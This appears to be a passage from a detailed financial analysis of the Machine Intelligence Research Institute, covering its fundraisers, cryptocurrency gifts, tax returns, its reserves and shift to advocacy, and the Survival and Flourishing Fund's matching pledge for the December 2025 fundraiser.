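Other donors had similar doubts. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* says that several told MIRI they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. It adds that a 2019 review of alignment research prominently cited these concerns. Open Philanthropy was evidently less concerned, since it made its two largest yearly commitments to MIRI after the policy began.

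### Why the fundraisers shrank

The total fell by about $1.55 million between 2017 and 2018. The published figures suggest the cause was a drop in cryptocurrency gifts rather than the secrecy policy MIRI had just announced. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), cryptocurrency prices were much lower than a year before, and only about 6% of the money came from holders of cryptocurrency. That is about $57,000, compared with $1.65 million in 2017.

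Everything else together rose slightly, from about $850,000 to about $895,000. The loss of cryptocurrency gifts therefore accounts for the whole fall.

Matching schemes provided about 37% of the 2018 total. The poker players' campaign matched $229,000, employers more than $62,000 and Facebook about $40,000. MIRI's supporters had set early alarms for Facebook's $7 million matching fund on Giving Tuesday, an annual day of charitable giving, and the fund ran out within 16 seconds. Another scheme matched gifts according to the number of donors as well as the amount they gave, following a design that Buterin had helped to invent. MIRI attracted the most donors and won over 91% of the matching money, but it received only about $31,000 in ether from the whole campaign.

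Excluding cryptocurrency and matching money, donations fell by about a quarter, from roughly $750,000 in 2017 to $565,000 in 2018. MIRI's secrecy may have contributed, as may changes to US tax law that took effect in 2018 or the absence of one or two large gifts, such as the $100,000 that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave in 2017.

The total fell by about another $350,000 in 2019. Reduced matching explains this drop better than the price of cryptocurrency, which MIRI mentioned as a possible cause. MIRI took part in one outside matching scheme in 2019, compared with three in 2018, and the poker players' match alone had been worth about two-thirds of the drop. MIRI was comparing the cryptocurrency price with its 2017 level, but cryptocurrency holders had given only about $57,000 in 2018, so losing all of their gifts would have explained about a sixth of the drop.

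Secrecy can therefore explain fairly little of the 2019 drop, though it may have prevented growth. The fall in the number of donors, from 348 to 259, doesn't help much to settle the question, because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person and had many more of them in 2019.

MIRI suggested eight possible causes and said it did not know how much each had mattered. Some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate had left them to work directly on the problems they cared about. Others might have thought that a charity with MIRI's budget needed their money less. MIRI had also advised donors in earlier years to give sooner rather than later, so some may have given in 2017 or 2018 what they would otherwise have given in 2019.

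Chance probably mattered too. According to MIRI, one to four large donors strongly affected the result each year, and many of them gave only once or irregularly. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000. Because a few people had so much effect on the total, a difference of several hundred thousand dollars between two years is weak evidence of what most donors thought of MIRI.

The fundraisers had become much less important to MIRI's finances. The 2017 fundraiser raised about 72% of what MIRI spent the next year, compared with about 16% for the 2018 fundraiser and 8% for the 2019 one. Because Open Philanthropy was paying for most of its budget, MIRI could keep its research private even if it lost some small donors.

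### Two gifts in 2021

MIRI did not hold a fundraiser in 2020 or 2021, but in May 2021 it announced two cryptocurrency gifts together worth almost $20 million. This was more than Open Philanthropy's four general support grants combined and nearly four times the total of the five fundraisers in the table.

The larger gift came from the anonymous investor who had given in 2017. It consisted of 3,001 MKR tokens, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each. Holders of MKR vote on how MakerDAO is run. MakerDAO is a project that issues a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, usually against the dollar. MKR is not itself a stablecoin, and its price can rise and fall sharply.

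MIRI gave no reason for selling, but the terms of the gift suggest that it wanted to avoid the risk of a fall in price. The donor had set yearly limits in dollars for several years ahead, and MIRI paid its staff in dollars. If MIRI had kept the tokens and their price had halved, the gift would have been worth about $7.8 million, too little to provide the $2.5 million a year intended for 2021 to 2024. If the price had doubled, MIRI would have had another $15.6 million, but its future payroll would have depended on the price of one token.

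The day before the announcement, Buterin surprised MIRI with a gift of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. He had previously given a little over $1 million. MIRI ranked the new gift as its third-largest contribution, after the MKR gift and Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. MIRI's newsletter described the ether as a donation "to our research program", but MIRI announced no restriction on how it could use the money.

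Both donors gave about five months after Soares publicly admitted failure. The announcement did not include either donor's reasons, so it is unclear whether they had confidence in whatever MIRI planned next or had paid little attention to the setback.

The timing of the large gifts fits the cryptocurrency market better than it fits MIRI's research. The anonymous donor and Buterin both gave large sums during the 2017 boom and again during the 2021 boom. The anonymous donor's second gift was worth about 15 times the first, and Buterin's 2021 gift was worth nearly six times his December 2017 gift. Between the booms, some donors told MIRI they were waiting for a better ether price before giving again.

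When a cryptocurrency's price falls, a donor can remain just as committed to a charity and give it a tenth as much. Suppose a donor owns 10,000 tokens and is willing to give away a tenth of them. At $500 a token the gift is worth $500,000, and at $5,000 it is worth $5 million. If the donor gives at $5,000 and the price then falls back to $500, the remaining 9,000 tokens are worth $4.5 million, so even giving them all away would not match the first gift.

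Selling the MKR protected MIRI against a later fall in the value of that gift. But any further gift would depend on the donor's remaining wealth, and MIRI could not count on a donor giving again when prices recovered. Buterin's total on MIRI's April 2026 list is $5.4 million, about what he had given by May 2021, so he has given little or nothing since.

### The limit on spending

The donor's yearly limits released the MKR money in five steps.

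| Year | Newly available | Running total | Share of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 | 16% |
| 2022 | $2,500,000 | $5,000,000 | 32% |
| 2023 | $2,500,000 | $7,500,000 | 48% |
| 2024 | $2,500,000 | $10,000,000 | 64% |
| 2025 | $5,592,829 | $15,592,829 | 100% |

The MIRI newsletter compared this funding to a multi-year grant. Until 2024, it could replace a little over half of Open Philanthropy's yearly support, which was due to run out at the end of 2021.

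The schedule also meant that most of the money became available after MIRI's work had begun to change. MIRI could have spent at most $5 million of the gift before 2023, when its advocacy began, which left about $10.6 million, or 68%, for 2023 and later. Counting the 2024 allowance, about $8.1 million, just over half the gift, was still locked when MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024.

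The table gives the most that MIRI was allowed to spend from the gift and doesn't show what MIRI bought with it. Spending less than $2.5 million of the gift in one year didn't raise the limit for the next, so MIRI might have reached 2025 with more than $5.6 million left.

MIRI also had other money, including Buterin's gift. It spent $5.4 million in 2022, and the MKR gift could have covered at most 46% of that. When a charity has several sources of general funds, which one it uses for a particular salary is largely a matter of bookkeeping. Whichever of the two gifts MIRI used to pay its researchers, it had more of the other left for later work.

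## Living on reserves, 2020 to 2024

MIRI ended 2021 with net assets of $29.6 million, more than it spent in the next four years. It held no formal fundraiser between December 2019 and December 2025, so it could begin paying for advocacy in 2023 without first finding out whether donors wanted to fund that work.

### Income and spending by year

US charities report their finances each year on a public tax return, Form 990. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of these returns.

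| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.55 | 4.76 | 6.05 | −1.29 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.84 | 7.72 | +0.12 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 25.56 | 6.81 | +18.75 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 5.33 | −3.42 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 6.88 | −5.02 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 6.51 | −4.97 | 15.24 |

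The expenses match the 2020 peak of $7.7 million that MIRI reported in its December 2024 update and are close to the low of $5.4 million it reported for 2022. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a page that also draws on the returns, lists expenses of $5.36 million from MIRI's audited accounts for 2022, about $32,500 more than on the return.

Revenue on the return excludes changes in the value of investments that MIRI still holds, so net assets don't change by exactly the amount of each surplus or deficit. In 2022 net assets fell by $5.9 million, although the deficit was $3.4 million. Most of the difference was a paper loss of about $2.4 million, apparently on stocks and bonds.

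### The $25.6 million of 2021

Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)* reports that MIRI's revenue jumped to $25.6 million in 2021, partly because of Buterin's gift of ether. The amount matches the $25,558,423 on the return, but the explanation omits the anonymous investor's MKR tokens, which were worth over three times as much as the ether.

The two gifts account for almost four-fifths of MIRI's contributions in 2021. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, includes a five-year record of public support, from which charities leave out "unusual grants". The record shows only $5,307,865 for 2021, which is $20,463,456 less than MIRI's contributions that year. Subtracting Buterin's $4,378,159 from that difference leaves $16,085,297.

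The $16,085,297 is $492,468 more than MIRI received when it sold the MKR. MIRI also reported a loss of $495,133 on asset sales in 2021, so it seems to have recorded the tokens at their value on arrival and then sold them for slightly less. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), the audited accounts for 2024, support this. At the end of that year, MIRI had $6,085,297 that it could not yet spend, which is exactly $16,085,297 minus four yearly allowances of $2.5 million.

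Without the two gifts, 2021 would have been a fairly ordinary year, with contributions of $5.3 million and a deficit of about $1.2 million. Some of the $5.3 million probably came from Open Philanthropy. The contributions MIRI recorded from all donors in 2020 were slightly less than the two-year grant it received from Open Philanthropy that February, so it must have recorded part of that grant later.

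### How one gift produces years of deficits

MIRI counted the whole MKR gift as revenue in 2021, even though the donor had spread the spending over five years. It kept the part it could not yet spend in a separate balance, "net assets with donor restrictions". Each year it moved the newly available part into its unrestricted balance. This transfer, called a release, added nothing to that year's total revenue because MIRI had already counted the money. But the salaries MIRI paid with the released money counted as expenses in the year it paid them.

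The next table shows the effect in millions of dollars. The last column counts the gift as revenue only when the donor allowed MIRI to spend it.

| Year | Surplus or deficit on the return | With the MKR gift spread over time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +18.75 | +5.17 |
| 2022 | −3.42 | −0.92 |
| 2023 | −5.02 | −2.52 |
| 2024 | −4.97 | −2.47 |

MIRI's deficits for 2022 to 2024 add up to $13.4 million. Spreading the MKR gift over several years reduces them to $5.9 million, not much more than the adjusted surplus for 2021. Longterm Wiki describes MIRI's finances as having deteriorated significantly since 2021. MIRI did have much less money by 2024, but over half of the deficits came from recording the gift all at once.

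MIRI still ran deficits after these adjustments, because new donations paid for very little of its work. Contributions from 2022 to 2024 came to $3.4 million, about 18% of spending. The share was even lower for MIRI's own work in 2024. Of that year's $596,000 in contributions, $310,000 appears from the accounts to have been for AI Impacts, exactly half of the two-year grant that Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts in 2023. That left about $286,000 for MIRI itself, which spent about $5.9 million on everything except AI Impacts.

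Contributions had already fallen to $1.6 million in 2022, before the advocacy began, so these low donations don't show that donors rejected the new strategy. MIRI was also hardly asking for money. Its fundraising costs fell from about $158,000 in 2023 to $22,430 in 2024.

### Where MIRI kept the money

At the end of 2021, MIRI had $17.2 million in cash and $12.0 million in investments. Over the next three years it paid its bills mainly from the cash, which fell to $2.2 million, while the investments ended slightly higher at $12.6 million. MIRI was therefore correct when it wrote in December 2024 that most of its reserves were in a broad range of US and foreign stocks and bonds.

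MIRI's audited accounts for 2024 show an investment return of $1.42 million, nearly two and a half times what it received from donors. Investing the reserves also exposed MIRI to falls in the market, such as the one in 2022. A 20% fall at the end of 2024 would have cost it about $2.5 million, more than four months of spending.

### Paying for the new work

The yearly limit on the MKR gift had little effect on when MIRI spent its money. MIRI's unrestricted balance was $15.6 million at the end of 2021 and still $9.0 million at the end of 2024. It always had enough unrestricted money to pay for the whole following year, so it could have spent much more on research in 2022 if it had found research it wanted to fund. By its own account, it was looking for better plans at the time.

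MIRI's audited accounts show how quickly its spending changed after it chose a new plan. The 2025 figures come from the following year's accounts, MIRI's *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.10 million | $0.95 million |
| 2024 | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |

Spending on alignment research probably fell faster than spending in the research category as a whole, because the work counted in that category was also changing. On its 2022 tax return, MIRI described a core team continuing its research agendas and a new machine learning team working on an agenda sponsored by Soares. For 2024, it described only technical research in support of AI governance, and listed papers on the limits of AI evaluations and on verifying international agreements about AI development.

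Only a small part of MIRI's spending went to lobbying in the legal sense. It reported $56,933 in lobbying expenses for 2024, when the limit for a charity of its size was $475,435. The same return lists $232,701 for an earlier year, apparently 2023, which was a little over half of that year's limit.

The charitable purposes listed in MIRI's returns include doing research, raising awareness of the issue, and advising "laypeople around the world", so MIRI did not need a new purpose to begin public communication.

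MIRI explained its change of strategy openly on its blog, but it was slow to update *Transparency and Financials*, the web page on its goals and accounts. A donor who checked that page could still have got the wrong idea about MIRI's work. An older version called it "imperative" to work toward a theory of extraordinarily reliable AI agent designs. That version linked to the audit for 2023, which the auditors finished in October 2024, nine months after MIRI announced its new strategy. MIRI has since removed the sentence.

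### The fundraiser MIRI cancelled

MIRI planned to hold a formal fundraiser in 2024, its first since 2019. Earlier in the year it had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending by December. But its costs were lower than expected and its investments did well, so it projected year-end reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and called off the fundraiser.

MIRI wrote that these reserves covered more years of spending than those it had typically held during past fundraisers, and its tax returns support this. Its net assets at the end of 2018 were about one and a half times its 2019 spending, and at the end of 2019 they were only slightly more than its 2020 spending.

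MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, but its audited spending was $6.48 million. About $560,000 of this appears to have been for AI Impacts, so if the projection left that project out, MIRI exceeded it by around $0.3 million. At the end of the year, MIRI had nearly $15.0 million in cash, investments and other financial assets, including about $0.2 million for AI Impacts.

MIRI expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025 but spent $7.66 million. At its 2026 budget of about $8 million a year, its reserves at the end of 2024 would have lasted about 1.9 years without new income. In hindsight, MIRI had narrowly missed the target that led it to cancel the fundraiser, though it was still in no danger of running out of money soon.

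### An update as a test of demand

Instead of the fundraiser, MIRI published a short update on its work and finances. MIRI said it did not urgently need money but was unsure how many of the supporters of its alignment research in 2019 would support communication and policy work. It invited donations and expressions of interest over the next few months and said it would treat them as an early sign of how far it could expand.

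MIRI thought the new work might be easier to fund because scientists and the public had paid much more attention to the risk of extinction from AI in the previous two years. The argument for the work was also simpler. Donors to the old programme had to judge, or trust others to judge, whether a piece of mathematics would help make a future machine safe. The new argument was that building superintelligence before people were ready would probably be catastrophic, that they were nowhere near ready, and that they therefore shouldn't build it. MIRI added that few scientists were candid about this with policymakers and the public, and that it had a record of spreading such ideas.

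MIRI was less specific about why funding might be harder to find, saying that its strategy was very different and that the world had changed a lot in five years. It wrote that if donors were unwilling to give, it would have to change its plans drastically and scale back its ambitions.

The simplicity of the new argument makes it easier for new donors to agree, but it could also work against MIRI with existing ones. A donor who could not follow the agent foundations papers might have supported them out of respect for the people writing them. The same donor can easily form an opinion on whether governments should halt AI development, and may disagree with MIRI.

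The update was a weak test of either possibility. MIRI told readers that it had two years of money and did not urgently need more, so even an enthusiastic supporter had good reason to give elsewhere that winter. A poor response would therefore have been little evidence about support for the strategy, though a strong one would have been more informative because those donors would have given despite the lack of urgency.

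### The complaint about missing detail

One reader on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, found it unusual that an end-of-year review contained barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should consider MIRI over other organisations working on AI risk.

A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the update was light on details and said much of the year had gone into "revving up": hiring, starting new teams, moving to a larger office and preparing long-term communications projects that MIRI would announce later. As examples of public work, the staff member cited MIRI's newsletters, the governance team's new website and a forthcoming post about media appearances. The staff member also accepted the point about donors, saying that MIRI would welcome donations immediately but that donors could reasonably wait until it made a proper appeal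 the following year.

Roko, a forum user, had asked MIRI a similar question in 2024 about what it had done over the past 12 months with about $20 million in assets. Roko thought MIRI had 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022, perhaps from counting the people named on its return, which reports 32 employees for that year. Another reply from the communications team said that 2024 had looked quieter than 2023 largely because of the work of changing direction.

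The complaint was fair as a criticism of the update, which mostly described unfinished work, including a book and an introduction to AI risk. But MIRI had more to report. Its 2024 return lists three governance papers and appearances on *PBS News Hour* and two other programmes. Donors needed this kind of information to judge the new teams, and including it would have made the test of demand more useful.

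### Freedom to change, and a delayed test

Without the two gifts of 2021, MIRI would probably have had to make a major appeal to donors much earlier, in 2022 or 2023, before it announced its new strategy. If the gifts are subtracted from its returns and everything else stays the same, its net assets fall to about $4.9 million at the end of 2022 and roughly zero at the end of 2023. This estimate is rough because it ignores changes in the value of investments, and because MIRI would surely have cut costs or raised money before running out.

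Such an appeal would have been difficult in 2022, when MIRI had given up on its main research programme and had not yet settled on a replacement. A charity in that position has a strong incentive to present its existing work as promising or to adopt whatever plan donors favour. Because it had large reserves, MIRI could admit that it had no good plan and spend two years looking for one. It could also choose advocacy, which it considered very unlikely to succeed, without first persuading donors that the odds were better.

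The delay also gave donors some advantage, because they could examine MIRI's published work before it asked them for more money. In 2023, MIRI could have offered them little more than an intention to hire people.

Past donors who disliked MIRI's turn to advocacy could not take their money back. Donors usually influence a charity by deciding whether to give again, but that decision matters little when the charity has enough reserves to pay its staff for years. A former supporter who thought MIRI should have stayed with research could complain in 2024, but refusing to donate would not have stopped MIRI from hiring a communications team.

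MIRI also learned little about what its supporters thought. In 2024 it doubled its outreach spending and took on lease payments of about $1.25 million running into 2027, without knowing how many of its old funders would support the new work. If they had refused, it would have had roughly two years to shrink or find others. Its reserves had paid to start the new teams, but keeping them would require new donations, which MIRI did not formally request until December 2025.

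## The December 2025 fundraiser and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for MIRI's alignment research for years. In 2025 he also backed its advocacy by promising to match donations to its first public fundraiser since 2019.

### The routes Tallinn's money took

Tallinn has given MIRI $1,631,447 in his own name, according to MIRI's list of contributors, updated in April 2026. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), whose early grants he largely financed, gave another $1,101,000. SFF, which grew out of BERI's grantmaking in 2019, accounts for $3,372,000.

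These amounts add up to about $6.1 million. Tallinn's own share is probably somewhat lower, because BERI and SFF have both had other backers and MIRI's totals include matching funds. Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar, helped fund several of SFF's earlier rounds. MIRI lists him separately, with $773,137. SFF recommends grants and its funders pay them, so part of McCaleb's total may also have come on SFF's recommendation.

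The second SFF round of 2021 had three funders, according to SFF (2021), but Tallinn was the only funder in 2025. SFF awarded MIRI $1,607,000 that year, well after MIRI's turn to advocacy. If the April 2026 list includes this award, it accounts for nearly half of SFF's support for MIRI.

Tallinn could support the new work and still fund MIRI's older kind of research. In the same round, SFF (2025) recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, presumably the work of Sam Eisenstat, who did agent foundations research at MIRI. Half of this money was to go through MIRI. SFF also recommended $244,000 for two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network.

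Tallinn could support many groups at once because he was giving away so much. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported $51 million in grants for 2024. He had committed to at least $42 million, or 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price of $2,100. So the fortune behind SFF depended partly on ether, the same cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin gave to MIRI.

### Tallinn's views on slowing AI

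Tallinn publishes a list of philanthropic priorities, and SFF passes it to applicants and evaluators as guidance. The list includes restrictions on AI development such as certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with veto power, and a global off-switch. When a critic called these too weak to put real pressure on AI companies, Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

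These measures stop short of the international halt that MIRI wants, but some would need the same monitoring. Governments can't enforce a speed limit or use an off-switch without knowing where the relevant chips are and what they are being used for, a problem MIRI's governance team works on. The priorities are therefore a more direct argument for funding MIRI's governance work than for funding its book or media appearances.

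Tallinn told Semafor in *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed* that the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power developers may use to train new models. He had already invested in Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and had argued for giving a seat on its board to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy. But Tallinn thought the models Anthropic was pioneering were too risky.

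Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that critics have a fair point, but argues that prominent AI founders can raise money without him and that the world needs his philanthropy more if AI advances quickly. He is an unusual backer for MIRI because a halt would reduce the value of some of his investments, which makes it hard to explain his support by financial interest.

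### From opinions to grants

Tallinn does not simply pick the charities himself. SFF uses what it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", which works roughly as follows:

1. A charity applies to SFF and automatically requests a speculation grant, a quick early award that one of a group of trusted advisers can approve. Receiving one guarantees the charity a place in the main round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.
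2. The evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, at least skim every eligible application. For each charity they specify a "marginal utility function", a curve that shows how valuable they think another dollar would be at each level of funding.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
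5. Software combines all the curves and simulates where the money would go. Tallinn can make final changes.

Suppose one recommender rates the first $1 million for charity A at 10 points per dollar and anything beyond that at 4, and rates every dollar for charity B at 7. The recommender's first $1 million goes to A and the rest to B. But if somebody else has already directed $1 million to A, all of the first recommender's money goes to B. So a charity can do well with one enthusiastic supporter, even if the other recommenders prefer other charities.

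Open Philanthropy's committee also gave weight to enthusiasts by averaging its members' figures. But Tallinn can trust some recommenders with more money than others, and the result of a round depends heavily on those choices.

Of the 2025 round's twelve recommenders, six were in the Main Track, three in a Fairness Track and three in a Freedom Track. SFF (2024) had introduced the last two because it thought that left- and right-leaning people tend to champion different values, and that a search for consensus could neglect both sets. The Freedom Track's stated concerns include free speech, privacy, and the ability of self-governing territories to regulate technology differently.

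MIRI received $1,561,000, or 97% of its award, on the recommendation of the Freedom Track and the other $46,000 on that of the Main Track. The Freedom Track's name is a poor guide to why its recommenders supported MIRI, which seems an odd fit because it wants an international agreement to stop a technology. Recommenders could fund applications of any kind, and SFF noted that they often crossed the boundaries between tracks. MIRI's application can't have targeted freedom alone, because the applications that did received $1.11 million in total, less than MIRI's award.

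Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, two of the three Freedom Track recommenders, agreed to let SFF name them. Mowshowitz has also donated to MIRI, which lists $25,010 from him on its list of contributors. SFF publishes only each track's total, so outsiders can't tell how much of the award came from any one recommender.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were both recommenders in the Main Track, which was a conflict of interest. Under SFF's usual rules, recommenders declare such conflicts, stay out of the discussion except to answer questions, and may not direct money to the organisation concerned. MIRI received very little from the Main Track, which is consistent with those rules. Bourgon and Soares could still influence funding for groups that compete with MIRI for money, and other recommenders knew they were judging the work of fellow recommenders.

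SFF also used a simulated recommender that averaged everybody's valuations. It directed $3.58 million across the round, none of it to MIRI. This suggests that enthusiasm for MIRI was concentrated in a few people, but the Freedom Track had already provided most of the $1.6 million, which weakens the evidence. A recommender could value MIRI's work highly and still prefer to give additional money to other groups.

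Given the recommenders' valuations, a larger SFF budget would have added little to MIRI's award. In a list for other donors, SFF (2025) estimated what each charity would have received from a larger budget. MIRI would have received $30,000 of an extra $5 million, or $160,000 of an extra $15 million. Even with the extra $15 million, SFF's award would have fallen far short of MIRI's needs for the following year.

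### The matching pledge

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025. Tallinn described them as an experiment to encourage applicants to raise money more widely, since SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". Applicants could ignore the option. Another aim, according to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, was to defer partly to other donors on how much a charity should receive.

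An applicant chooses a matching rate, a deadline, the amount it wants first as an ordinary grant, and the amount of outside donations it hopes to match. If a charity requests $100,000 as an ordinary grant and then up to $200,000 in matching money, an award of $80,000 would be entirely an ordinary grant. An award of $250,000 would give the charity $100,000 outright and $150,000 as a matching pledge. Any amount above $300,000 would again be an ordinary grant.

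Charities had a reason to accept the extra work, because choosing a pledge could increase their award. SFF's software first calculates what each charity would receive without matching and how much the recommenders value that grant. It then estimates the value again, including the outside donations that the pledge might attract. The second value divided by the first is the "leverage multiplier". The software multiplies every recommender's valuation of the charity by this number and allocates the money again. For example, a grant worth 100 points alone and 150 with the outside money has a multiplier of 1.5.

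MIRI might therefore have received less if it had asked for an ordinary grant. It chose a one-to-one match on outside donations and the earliest available deadline, 31 December 2025. SFF's pledge to MIRI was the largest of the 29 it announced. SFF intended to match partial amounts above a small minimum. The pledge was not legally binding, and Tallinn kept the right of final approval.

SFF and MIRI described the size of the match differently. SFF lists a matching pledge of $1,392,000 and a speculation grant of $215,000, which add up to the $1,607,000. MIRI told donors that it would receive the whole $1.6 million only if they matched it. Both accounts can be right, because SFF made some speculation grants conditional on matching but does not say which. If MIRI's speculation grant was unconditional, about $1.4 million depended on other donors' gifts, and MIRI would have received the other $215,000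 regardless.

### Deriving the $6 million target

In its appeal, MIRI (2025) said it needed $16 million to cover two years at its median annual budget of $8 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, which left a gap of $6 million. The match could cover $1.6 million of this, and donors would have to give the other $4.4 million.

MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million, of which donors would give $8.4 million. It did not derive the $10 million step by step, but the same rule gives that figure. At the upper end of its projections, MIRI would spend about $10 million a year, or $20 million over two years, which is $10 million more than it expected to have.

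The targets reflected MIRI's plans far more than its expectations of what donors would give. MIRI had no recent fundraiser to go by, and it said it did not know how many past funders would support its communications and governance work. It also expected to have spent $7.1 million by the end of 2025, but the audited figure was $7.66 million. The true gap may therefore have been somewhat larger than $6 million, depending on its investment returns.

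The median budget divides as follows, in millions of dollars. MIRI rounded the amounts, so they don't add up exactly.

| Category | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Outreach | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Research | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

MIRI called this a roughly even split, although outreach is about 40% larger than research. The appeal explained only in a footnote that communications work counts as outreach and most governance work as research.

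About two-thirds of the budget was for staff, including $0.6 million to $1 million for new hires. Because salaries recur every year, MIRI wanted reserves before it hired. It wrote that it did not yet know whether it would add one or two people to the communications team or many more, partly because its funding was uncertain.

MIRI proposed three communications jobs. One person would follow AI news and coordinate responses, another would measure which arguments worked, and a third would maintain relations with allied groups, journalists and safety teams at AI companies. MIRI planned to produce less new material and to help other people reach their own audiences. The governance team planned to move from broad questions, such as whether governments could monitor the chips used for advanced AI, to the laws and technical steps that monitoring would require.

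This appeal was much fuller than the December 2024 update, which had prompted at least one reader to ask what MIRI had done all year. MIRI could now point to a book that had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and to interviews with millions of views. Several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book affected their thinking. Bourgon had just testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and a member of the governance team had spoken to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers about verifying limits on AI.

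MIRI wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that it was still unclear how much better conversations with policymakers would lead to action. A donor in December 2025 could see that MIRI had attracted attention, but could not know whether that attention would bring a halt closer.

### What donors gave

Donors gave $1,802,437 and secured the full match. MIRI reports the total as both $3,402,437 (56.7% of the target) and $3,409,437. The first figure is $7,000 lower because MIRI rounded the $1,607,000 match to $1.6 million.

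The 56.7% figure slightly overstates donors' response because it includes the match Tallinn had promised before the fundraiser opened. MIRI received 41% of the $4.4 million it had asked donors to give.

Donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on. Nearly a third of the total, $582,427, came on 31 December. That was both the deadline for the match and the last day Americans could make a gift and deduct it from their 2025 income, so it is unclear from the timing whether the match or the tax deduction moved people to give. Some donors may also have waited to see whether MIRI would reach the match without them.

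About 350 people gave, by MIRI's estimate:

| Donors | Number | Share of donations | Approximate amount | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | $1.12 million | $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | $0.68 million | $3,500 |

The averages don't describe a typical donor in either group, so a typical returning donor may not have given twice as much as a typical new one. About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more, so about 300 gave less. If those 300 gave $500 each, they contributed $150,000 in total and the other 50 gave an average of about $33,000. The true figures are unknown, but this pattern would be similar to 2017, when about two-thirds of the donors together gave less than 7% of the money.

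One large gift can also account for much of the difference between the groups. If a single returning donor gave $500,000, the average for the other 154 would be about $4,000. MIRI also counts all anonymous donors as one person, which makes the average gift look larger.

MIRI still got a partial answer to the question it had been asking since 2024. A substantial group of past supporters was willing to pay for its advocacy, or at least trusted MIRI enough to pay for whatever it chose to do. Returning donors alone gave about $1.1 million, more than all donors gave in either the 2018 or the 2019 fundraiser. MIRI named 18 of its larger donors to the 2025 fundraiser, and all 18 appear on its list of contributors. Three of them have lifetime totals above $500,000.

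MIRI has not reported how many of its 2018 and 2019 donors gave again, so it is hard to tell how many former supporters stayed away. Its 155 returning donors could include people who first gave as early as 2008 or as recently as early 2025. Those who did not return might have objected to the new strategy, or just lost interest or had less money to give after six years.

The 195 new donors are the clearer success for the new strategy. More than half of the people who gave in 2025 had never given before, and they gave more than the whole 2019 fundraiser raised.

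### Whether it was MIRI's largest fundraiser

MIRI announced that the December donations had "already made this our largest fundraiser ever", but did not give any earlier totals. The obvious comparison is with 2017, when the poker players provided the matching money.

| | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total with matching offer | $2,504,625 | $3,402,437 |
| Matching offer | $300,000 | $1,600,000 |
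| Total without matching offer | $2,204,625 | $1,802,437 |
| Donors | 358 | About 350 |

The 2025 fundraiser set a record, by about $900,000, only if Tallinn's matching money is included. Donations alone were about 18% lower than in 2017. Including the match is reasonable, since MIRI received the money and needed donors to unlock most or all of it, but the record is poor evidence that ordinary donors had become more generous.

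US consumer prices rose by about 30% between the two fundraisers, so the 2017 total would be worth around $3.3 million in 2025 dollars, only slightly less than the new record. MIRI had also become much more expensive to run. The 2017 fundraiser raised 72% of what MIRI spent the following year, while the 2025 total, including the match, was about 43% of the planned budget for 2026.

### Whether each gift counted double

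The match nearly doubled donors' combined contributions. Tallinn matched the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar but not the last $200,000 or so, which works out to an average of about 89 cents per dollar donated.

A donor's $1,000 gift adds $2,000 to MIRI's funds only if part of the match would otherwise go unclaimed. If other donors would claim the whole match anyway, the gift adds $1,000. A donor who saw a 40% chance that part of the match would go unclaimed could expect the gift to add about $1,400.

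Most individual gifts turned out not to increase the matching money MIRI received. Donations exceeded the match by about $200,000, so MIRI could have lost any one gift smaller than that and still received the full match. But donors couldn't know this in advance. Only $514,853 had come in by Christmas, and by the end of 30 December the total was about $1.22 million, still roughly $380,000 short. People who gave on the last day had good reason to think that their gifts might affect how much of the match MIRI received.

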